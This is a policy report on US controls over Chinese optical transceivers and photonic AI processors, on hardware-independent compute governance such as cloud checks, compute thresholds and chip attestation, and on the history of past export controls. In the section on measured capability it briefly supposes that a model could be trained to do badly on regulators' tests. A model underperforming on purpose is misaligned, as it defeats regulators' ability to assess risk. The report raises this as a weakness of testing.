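Western suppliers could not quickly replace Chinese production. Counterpoint Research thinks they lack the factory space and automated assembly lines to do so within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI also expects that replacing the largest Chinese makers would take years, with assembly and testing as the bottleneck. A shortage would be expensive because a cluster's processors cannot work together until the links between them are in place.

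Chinese module makers depend on American companies too. They buy signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell and many of their lasers from Lumentum and Coherent. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 90 per cent of their revenue from the fastest modules comes from abroad, mainly from American hyperscalers. The United States could therefore stop much of Innolight's production, but American customers would run short of modules first.

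China could retaliate by withholding materials. Fusion Worldwide, a distributor of electronic parts, puts China's share of refined indium at about 70 per cent, and Chinese exporters have needed a licence for indium phosphide since February 2025. Cignal AI says China's rare-earth controls could also cut off the supply of optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into a laser.

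A badly drafted photonics control could disrupt a trade far larger than the industry it targets. Chinese companies' 60 per cent share of the $7.7 billion optical components market in the first quarter was worth about $4.6 billion, or $9.2 billion over six months at that rate. Lightelligence earned less than $3 million from optical computing in the first half of 2026, roughly 3,000 times less. Current sales are, however, a poor measure of what photonic computing might become.

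### The proposed ban on new Chinese transceivers

On 4 August 2026, Reuters revealed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) planned to ban new models of Chinese optical modules. Officials wanted the ban to take effect before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026). Li's *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (2026) reported that Chinese optical suppliers lost $19.1 billion in market value, while Caixin's *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (2026) reported sharp gains for North American suppliers.

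The administration fears that the modules could help China steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. Cignal AI rejects this because a transceiver only converts signals, stores nothing and often carries encrypted traffic. But the FCC's July order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), notes that hidden functions in a chip can lie dormant for years and disrupt a device without reading any data. That makes sabotage a more plausible danger than spying, although neither the FCC nor Cignal AI cites a case of either through a transceiver.

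The likely legal tool is the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The FCC can add equipment only after another part of the government finds that it poses such a risk. In *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects a ban to be modelled on the recent ones on drones and routers, which depend on where a product was made. It would also cover foreign-made modules from American companies, unless they obtained conditional approval. Cignal AI thinks the government may target particular companies instead, since Chinese makers have built factories in Thailand and could avoid a ban based on production in China. Models that already have authorisation would probably stay on sale, according to TrendForce's analysis on I-Connect007.

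In September several outlets reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided new US restrictions. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, wrote that the FCC's final equipment rule left them out, and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, described the rule as one on parts from companies already on the Covered List. That description matches the July order, which the FCC adopted about two weeks before Reuters reported the separate plan for a ban, so the reports are weak evidence that the government has dropped that plan. BTW Media points out that the order does cover transceivers from companies on the list, such as Huawei. The FCC does not appear to have added transceivers to the list by early December 2026.

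Cignal AI doubted from the start that the ban would happen, partly because the administration had exempted optical modules from its tariffs in 2025. China's embassy promised "necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed Chinese interests. A ban could also help China's AI industry, because if Innolight lost American customers, it would have spare capacity for Chinese data centres.

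### Listing particular companies

The government could also restrict named companies and leave the rest of the industry alone. The effect depends heavily on which list it uses.

In June 2026 the Defense Department added Innolight to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, which then had 188 entries, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). The listing mainly restricts military procurement, so hyperscalers can still buy Innolight's modules. China's reply was also limited. Its finance ministry named 46 American companies in a notice but exempted their businesses in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026).

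The Commerce Department's Entity List is much stricter, because suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology. Huawei and a military electronics institute in Nanjing that studies photonics are already on it. Adding SinTone or Lightelligence would have little effect on foreign telecoms companies, since neither is a major supplier to them, but it could make it harder for the two companies to buy American test instruments and design software. Adding Innolight, however, could cut off the Broadcom and Marvell chips inside modules for American data centres. Listing Shanghai Jiao Tong University would mainly affect research, including work on optical sensors and communications unrelated to AI.

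Listings also need good evidence. In November 2026 the Defense Department removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec from its list under a court order. The judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT and the lidar maker Hesai have also challenged their listings.

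### Limits on investment

The Treasury could add photonic processors to the US rules on investment in Chinese technology companies. This would cover private start-ups and the management advice that often comes with American investment. It would hardly affect published research or purchases of telecoms equipment and sensors.

The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so they would not stop Americans from buying Lightelligence's shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury has a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose shares Americans may not buy. Morrison Foerster (2026) warns that companies on the Defense Department's list may face a higher risk of being added to the Treasury's.

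Chinese photonics has state funding, and Lightelligence has listed successfully, so American money is probably not the industry's greatest need, and know-how may matter more. In January 2024 CSIS described Lightelligence as a US-based company with some Chinese funding, but it is now a Shanghai company. Reviewing foreign investment in American photonics start-ups could therefore do more than restricting American investment in China. Investment can also create a supplier that the investor later needs. The House committee cited Google's 2014 investment in Innolight as American support for Chinese photonics, but Innolight now supplies the American hyperscalers.

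### Design software and performance thresholds

Controls on photonic design software would affect almost every user of photonics. Engineers use the same programs to design processors, optical links, lidar for cars and medical sensors. As with gate-all-around software, BIS would struggle to show that a program was "specially designed" for processors. American companies such as Synopsys are strong in this market, but the Belgian company Luceda sells an alternative, and researchers can use free programs such as Meep.

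In May 2025 the United States imposed a broader software restriction, requiring licences to supply Chinese customers with chip design software. China had already introduced rare-earth controls in April in response to American tariffs, although Tom's Hardware describes them as retaliation for the software restriction. Washington withdrew the restriction in July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments. The episode shows how quickly the United States may give up a control when China can withhold something American industries need.

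A control on photonic processors above a set performance level would be much more precise. It would cover the most powerful American processors and the know-how behind them. It would exempt transceivers, lidar and other sensors because they do not multiply large tables of numbers. A general licence like the one for quantum know-how would limit the burden on research. If the threshold were equivalent to the present 4,800 TPP, the control would cost exporters of today's slower photonic processors almost nothing. Like any listing of photonic processors, it would be useful mainly if an American company took a clear lead.

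## Oversight that does not depend on how chips are made

If many older factories could make competitive AI hardware, governments would have to rely more on tools that apply after a chip is made, when someone installs it in a data centre, rents it out, or uses it to train or run a model. None of these tools depends on a chokepoint in manufacturing, but several depend on hardware in other ways. For example, some rest on laws that cover only listed chips.

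*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Deployable" mechanisms work now, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science, and others still need research or are speculative. The table lists the main tools roughly from least to most dependent on the kind of hardware.

| Tool | What it relies on | Would it survive displacement? | Ansari's rating |
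|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI models | Tests of what a model can do | Yes | Not rated |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The provider's cooperation | Yes, where the government has authority over the provider | Near-term |
| Training-compute thresholds | An estimate of the operations used in training | Mostly | Deployable, for reporting |
| Reporting of large sites by power use | A link between electricity and computing | Less well as efficiency rises | Deployable, for rough detection |
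| Licensing of remote access | A list of controlled chips, and TPP | Only if BIS rewrites it | Not rated |
| Location checks and attestation | Security features in each chip | Only if the new chips' makers add them | Near-term to research |
| Export controls on chips | A few manufacturers | Mostly not | Deployable |

### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud provider can check who a customer is, who owns the company and why it wants the computing power, whatever kind of processor does the work. Providers also record each customer's usage for billing. The main difficulty is that a customer can split a large job among several providers. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory have hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. A customer can also hide its identity behind a shell company. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the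 AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that a smuggler can set one up within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. Both arrangements were legal at the time, but deals of this size now need a licence under the November rule, since even 758 of the older H100s exceed its threshold.

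American authority over a foreign data centre comes largely from the chips inside it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that BIS granted some chip licences for China on the condition that recipients screen their own customers. An Indonesian data centre that bought photonic processors from a Chinese company would need no such licence, so it would not have to meet such conditions. Customer checks would still work technically after new hardware displaced today's chips, but the United States could impose them only on providers in its own jurisdiction, or with other governments' help.

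BIS also has few tools to control who rents chips located in the United States, because delivering chips to an American company there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, would treat remote access as an export. That could give BIS a basis for covering any kind of processor, although BIS would still need a way to measure the computing power on offer.

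Tan also gives reasons for restraint. Customer checks raise providers' costs and could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, a risk that would grow if the alternatives became competitive. American intelligence agencies may also learn something about Chinese AI developers when those developers use American clouds.

### Power use as a signal

A power meter works on any hardware. Governments can require operators to report sites above a certain load. Infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared sites, which makes power use one of the few signals available from a country that does not cooperate.

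The weakness of a meter is that it measures electricity, not computing. Suppose a government requires reports from AI sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, and one site draws 100. If new hardware were 10 times as efficient, the same work would need only 10 megawatts, and the operator would no longer have to report the site. The government could lower the limit to 5 megawatts, but it would then receive reports on many more sites, most of them with much less computing power. If the operator instead kept using 100 megawatts, it would still have to report the site, but officials who assumed the site had ordinary chips would underestimate its computing power by a factor of 10.

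Partial displacement would matter less. If the new hardware took over work that used 60 of the 100 megawatts, the site would still draw 46 megawatts, 40 for the remaining work and 6 for the new hardware. Complete photonic systems are not yet more efficient than Nvidia's chips, so power use remains a useful signal for now.

Even with present hardware, high power use shows only that a site is large. Climate simulations can produce similar loads, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies them as AI training. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to disguise their work. It would probably also need new training data for photonic or analogue systems.

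### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws set a threshold for the computing used to train a model rather than for the speed of a chip. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the best-known example. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

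Developers can estimate the number of operations in two ways, with an error of up to 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They can start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or they can start from the design of the model. For most language models, a common approximation is:

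training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. This number is the same for graphics processors and photonic chips, so the threshold would still largely work if the hardware changed. However, cheaper hardware would let more developers reach it.

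The legal wording may still let a developer argue that multiplying two voltages or beams of light does not count as a floating-point operation. Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* covers operations on floating-point numbers, which digital computers store as a whole number scaled by an exponent.

### Why operation counts suit some hardware badly

Estimating computation from the hardware works poorly for neuromorphic chips, because the number of operations depends on how many neurons fire, or send pulses. Suppose a chip has a million neurons with 1,000 connections each. If every neuron fires, the chip performs a billion operations in one step, but if only 2 per cent fire, it performs 20 million. The peak figure would then be 50 times too high, and the correct figure would change with every input. An analogue chip performs a more predictable number of multiplications, but a plain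 count does not show how accurate they are.

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that rules based on operation counts could miss powerful neuromorphic systems. They cite a test in which IBM's NorthPole ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at about 73 times the energy efficiency of an H100. The test exaggerates the advantage because the H100 handled one request at a time, its least efficient way of working, while NorthPole handled 28. NorthPole also calculated entirely with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 16 bits for part of the work. NorthPole is a digital chip, too, so BIS could count its operations in the usual way. The result is better evidence that operation counts reveal little about efficiency than that rules based on them could miss a powerful system.

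### Energy, cost or measured capability

Energy is the easiest substitute to measure. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that developers of general-purpose models already have to document energy consumption. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the European Commission estimate the amount of training from a combination of cost, time and energy when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk. But a fixed energy limit has the same weakness as power reporting, because more efficient hardware would let a developer train a stronger model with the same energy.

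Kashif and colleagues propose that chipmakers publish the energy needed for one output on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a graphics processor. Energy per output would be a poor threshold for controls, since an efficient sensor would score better than a huge cluster, but it could correct estimates of computing capacity based on a site's power use. A 100-megawatt site that uses 1 joule per token can produce 100 million tokens a second, and so can a 10-megawatt site that uses 0.1 joules per token. An inspector who knew each site's power use and energy per token would treat the two sites alike.

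Cost shows which developers have the most resources, whatever hardware they use. But companies can divide spending among subsidiaries, and a state can supply chips or electricity below cost. A cost limit would also become too high if new hardware made training much cheaper.

Measured capability is the only one of these substitutes that does not change with the hardware. It is also the closest to what regulators care about, since *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) attributes systemic risk to a model's capabilities or its reach. The Act already lets regulators classify a model as posing systemic risk based on tests, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

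Tests have drawbacks too. A developer might train a model to do badly on them, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent that. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. They suggest using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now improve models by giving them more computing time to answer. A regulator could add energy and cost to this first filter and use test results to decide which models need stricter rules. The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law as hardware becomes more efficient.

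Rules on models would still need some changes for chips that learn while in use, because the model could change after regulators test it. Kashif and colleagues suggest that such chips record what share of their weights has changed recently. A sudden jump in that share would show that the model needed another test.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the US export-control entry for AI model weights, which BIS had created as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. That entry also relied on an operation count, set at 10²⁶ for training.

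### How attestation and location checks work

Attestation lets an outsider verify remotely which chip they are connected to and what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and a fingerprint of its software, signed with the secret key. The verifier then checks the signature with a matching public key. The random number prevents the chip's owner from reusing an old report. Nvidia's H100 already has such features, which cloud customers use to protect their data.

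A location check times a signed reply of this kind. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Adding a delay can only make the chip seem further away. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the verifier needs servers fairly near the permitted sites. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

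The check locates the device that holds the key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could leave a device in Malaysia to answer the server while the chip worked in China. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security features do not usually design them to resist a well-resourced owner who has the chip in hand. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack mainly the software. Better-equipped groups could extract keys by measuring tiny changes in power use, and a state could alter the circuits, though not on thousands of chips. For states, Ansari therefore recommends designs in which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, rather than designs meant to make tampering impossible.

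Other proposals go further, such as offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a digital licence as it works and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Ansari rates such off-switches as still needing research, along with meters that securely count a chip's operations. One estimate is that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A government that waited for strong signs of displacement would probably start too late.

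### Could a photonic accelerator carry these features?

A hybrid photonic accelerator could carry hardware controls on its digital control chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing a "guarantee processor" between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure that erases the cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it. The control chip is already in roughly that position, because data passes through it on the way to and from the optical core. It could also measure how much computation the core does by counting passes, since each pass involves a fixed number of multiplications (4,096 in Lightelligence's PACE).

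An older manufacturing process is not a serious obstacle either. One published design for a circuit that checks licences needs about 40,000 transistors, which would occupy roughly 0.003 square millimetres at the density of Nvidia's 28-nanometre M40. Ansari thinks the circuit will need more transistors than this once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even ten times the area would be negligible. The enclosure would have to include the optical core, because otherwise the owner could connect the core to a different control chip.

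The maker's cooperation is much harder to obtain. The US government could require an American photonics company to include these features as a condition of export. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would similarly require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. But the government could not easily make Lightelligence add a key that American officials trust. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that their scheme would not stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the feature.

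### The case for layered controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the United States and its partners should "govern through layers" and not rely on chip controls alone. The layers could include training-compute thresholds, limits on who can use finished models and on what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all of them would be much harder than evading one. For example, if three layers each independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would succeed.

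That arithmetic holds only if everyone has to pass through the layers. A Chinese company that trained its own model on Chinese photonic chips in a Chinese data centre would avoid all three, and a fourth layer of the same kind would not help. Chatham House accepts part of this objection, since it warns that separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions.

Controls on remote access also depend on chip controls for much of their effect. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad largely because they cannot buy enough of them at home. If they could buy equally good hardware from a domestic supplier, refusing to rent them computing power would do little to hinder them. Limits on remote access therefore add to the effect of chip controls but cannot replace them.

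Layered controls are more useful against criminal groups, small companies and others who depend on someone else's hardware or models. The AI Act also applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, including Chinese ones, whatever chips the developer used. A government mainly concerned with the safety of AI products sold in its own country would therefore lose little if new hardware displaced today's chips, while one trying to limit a rival's military use of AI would lose much more.

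Limiting a rival that makes its own hardware would probably require an agreement with it. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, and inspectors can visit a site whatever processors it contains. Methods for verifying what a large cluster has computed without revealing the owner's secrets still need research. Inspectors would also have to watch for chips that never reached a declared site. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres, but an agreement that covered photonic and analogue processors would have to include mature-node factories in many more places.

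## What past controls lost by coming too early or too late

A government that controls a technology too early or too broadly can lose sales and partners for little gain in security, while one that waits too long may act after its rival has already bought what it needs. American controls on satellites, supercomputers and chipmaking include examples of both mistakes and give a rough idea of the harm each does.

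### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed at launch. American companies allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the cause of this failure and an earlier one, and officials feared the advice would improve China's ballistic missiles. Congress responded with a law that, from 1999, placed all commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons. No other space-faring country treated all commercial satellites as munitions.

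The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). The Space Review used a different measure and found a drop from 83 to 50 per cent, but did not attribute the drop to export rules alone.

Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the weapons rules explain much less of the fall in the American share than the industry claimed. The share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while the rules still applied. The industry's statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* described an early study that attributed a 30-point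 fall in 2000 alone to the rules. If that study used launch-year revenue, most of the satellites it counted were ordered by 1997, before Congress acted.

The delay does not rule out an effect by 2002–05, because customers ordered many of those satellites in 1999 or later. But American satellite makers had other troubles in those years. Iridium and Globalstar, two of their large customers, went bankrupt, and the dot-com crash hurt the whole telecommunications industry. The starting point was also unusually high, since Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999.

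Lost sales give another rough estimate of the rules' effect. In a 2007 government study, American space companies estimated that they had lost an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales because of the rules in 2003–06. World satellite manufacturing revenue was then roughly $10 billion a year. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the losses would account for only about 6 percentage points of market share, or roughly a quarter of the 22-point fall. The companies had an interest in reporting large losses, but they could not count foreign customers who never asked them for a price. The rules probably explain a substantial part of the fall, but less than half.

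Foreign competitors did use the rules in their marketing. The French company Alcatel Space began offering "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and 223 American organisations told the government that export rules had encouraged such products. But the first of these satellites did not reach orbit until April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline. Investigators later found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose makers had not obtained the required licences, and by 2013 the manufacturer had stopped offering it. The effect on research is also uncertain. A US Air Force thesis by Landry, *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation*, found no significant evidence that the rules had directly affected innovation in the American space industry.

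The benefits are less disputed. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that controlling commonly available satellites as weapons brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Other countries sold equivalent satellites, and when foreign buyers avoided American parts, the US government learned less about their space programmes. The departments still wanted to require licences for these satellites, but under the Commerce Department's more flexible rules.

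They could not make that change themselves, because the 1999 law had taken away the president's power to move satellites to another list. Congress restored the power in a defence law for 2013, and a State Department rule revised the munitions list from November 2014. Sales to China remained banned. A mistaken control on photonic processors would be easier to correct if BIS imposed it by regulation than if Congress wrote it into law.

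### Supercomputers and the measure that failed

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers because they could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China or Russia. The government raised that limit to 28,000 in August 2000 and later to 85,000. In January 2002 it raised the limit to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

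Ordinary computers improved so fast that a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

It is disputed whether the government relaxed the rules too soon in 1996. Computer makers said foreign rivals would take their sales. But GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia, and that these countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. The commercial case for relaxing the rules was therefore weak at first, but it grew stronger as ordinary processors improved.

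Raising the limit did not solve a second problem, which was that the rules applied to single machines while users had learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit at the time. By 2004, 16 to 32 desktop computers had the same combined theoretical speed as a single machine at the 190,000 MTOPS limit.

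Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO's report also does not establish that any country designed a better weapon because of the gap. A study that the Defense Department relied on had concluded that nobody had enough information to judge which countries could make good use of such computers. So although the measure's failure is well documented, the resulting harm is unknown.

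The government was slow to replace MTOPS. In December 2000 government and industry experts agreed that the measure was outdated, partly because it did not account for new processor designs. GAO recommended that a panel of experts study alternatives. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but gave GAO no documents showing this. The president did not adopt a new formula, measured in Weighted TeraFlops, until February 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report explaining the change to Congress did not fully cover three subjects required by law: foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security.

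The new formula counted calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which physicists use in simulations. AI chips mostly work with much shorter numbers, so BIS later needed another measure, the current TPP. The new data-centre rule avoids the clustering mistake by adding up all the chips at a site. But officials took five years to replace a formula they knew was outdated, and a similar delay could happen again with photonic hardware, which TPP does not clearly cover.

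### EUV machines, refused since 2019

ASML had a Dutch licence to send one EUV machine to SMIC, but the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) dates the ban on SMIC to December 2020, when the United States put the company on its Entity List. Either way, ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

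The block on exporting EUV lithography machines to China, often cited as an early control that worked, came before China had any installed machines to keep running or could build up a stock. The technology was already in use by then. ASML shipped 26 EUV machines in 2019, and TSMC was using them in production. Governments therefore knew exactly what they were restricting, and they had to persuade only one company and one country. ASML lost little business because it had plenty of other customers.

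TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, so nobody should have expected the refusal to stop SMIC from making them without EUV, as it had by 2021. Critics treat SMIC's chips as proof that the refusal failed, but a better test is how far SMIC could go beyond 7 nanometres and how cheaply. Hogan cites estimates from 2023 that put the share of working chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process between somewhat below half and somewhat above it, compared with an industry norm of at least 90 per cent.

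SMIC has kept improving. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, who predicted in October 2023 that SMIC could reach 5 nanometres with the equipment it had. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process and found that it was still substantially less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips, which had been in production since 2020. MERICS had earlier estimated, based on SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, that the company was about five years behind.

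The refusal probably accounts for a good part of that lag, but nobody can say how much, because SMIC was already behind in 2019 and later controls on other machines slowed it further. Even experienced chipmakers also needed years to learn to use EUV well. The refusal has given China a reason to develop its own EUV technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

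### DUV machines and memory, controlled after heavy purchases

Restrictions on the more advanced DUV machines came much more slowly. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on them in January 2023, and Japan's rules took effect that July. The Dutch licence requirement began in September, but ASML already had licences that let it ship some of the machines until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers therefore had between six and eleven months' warning.

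ASML's quarterly results show how sales changed:

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% |
| April–June 2023 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 46% |
| October–December 2023 | 39% |
| January–March 2024 | 49% |
| April–June 2024 | 49% |
| July–September 2024 | 47% |
| October–December 2024 | 27% |

ASML's machine sales to China rose from about €1.8 billion in the first half of 2023 to about €4.7 billion in the second. In December 2023, the last month before the deadline, Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands, around ten times as much as a year earlier.

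Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said it was filling old orders, because during the chip shortage it had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers wanted. China's share also stayed high for nine months after the deadline, when ASML could no longer freely sell the restricted models. Chinese companies were evidently buying many ordinary machines for mature-node factories, perhaps partly because they feared wider controls later. The sales figures do not separate these motives, so they give only an upper limit on how much equipment the delay let through.

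Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed a similar pattern. BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month, but Chinese companies had expected them. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling the memory, and that China had accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. Chinese customs statistics do not list high-bandwidth memory separately, so there is no official import figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks before the ban. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

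Buyers eventually use up a stock of memory, but a DUV lithography machine can work for decades if its owner can get parts and repairs. A late control on components therefore begins to work once the stock is gone, while a late control on machines mainly limits further growth unless governments also restrict servicing, as the MATCH Act would. Photonic equipment is more like DUV machines than memory.

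Waiting gave the American, Dutch and Japanese governments time to write compatible rules, which they needed because American controls alone would have left ASML and Japanese companies free to sell. But the governments did not have to let companies keep shipping the restricted models for most of a year after agreeing to control them.

### Do controls push rivals towards other hardware?

Critics argue that chip controls encourage China to develop technologies that make the controls irrelevant. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the controls led China to commit "massive resources" to its own chip research, citing an AI chip made of carbon nanotubes as one example. It also reports that China publishes twice as many papers on chip design and production as the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export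 bans* turns the same finding into a claim about "next-gen" chips and links it to the controls.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global chip research* counted about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 34 per cent had Chinese authors and 15 per cent had American ones. Among the most-cited tenth of papers, the shares were 50 and 22 per cent. The count covers all chip research, not just alternatives to present hardware. It leaves out patents and companies' unpublished work, although companies do much of the research on chips.

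The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as chip research:

| Source and period | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2018–2023 | Chip design and fabrication | 34% | 15% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2019–2024 | The same subject, but far fewer papers | 22% | 13% |
| National Science Board, 2023 | All semiconductor research | 42% | 6% |

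In the Emerging Technology Observatory's newer table, China and the United States are also tied among the most-cited papers, with 18 per cent each. The last row comes from the National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025), which splits credit for a joint paper among its authors' countries. By these figures, China publishes between 1.7 and 6.5 times as much as the United States.

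China's lead began long before October 2022. Chinese output has exceeded American output every year since 2011, according to the National Science Board. American output peaked in 2018 and had fallen by 31 per cent by 2023, widening the gap. Interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2021) found that China's share of papers at three of the most selective conferences also rose, from 4 per cent in 2015 to 10 per cent in 2020.

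China's share of semiconductor papers did not obviously jump after 2022 either. It was 42 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026). Research can take years to fund, carry out and publish, so it may be too early to see an effect from the October 2022 controls. That date is also an imperfect starting point, because the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC in 2020. Those earlier measures may have encouraged some of the later growth, but they cannot explain why China was ahead by 2011.

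Better evidence comes from an older control, a 2007 US rule that required licences for certain goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. Officials had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The two groups were fairly similar, so differences that appeared after 2007 are probably due to the rule.

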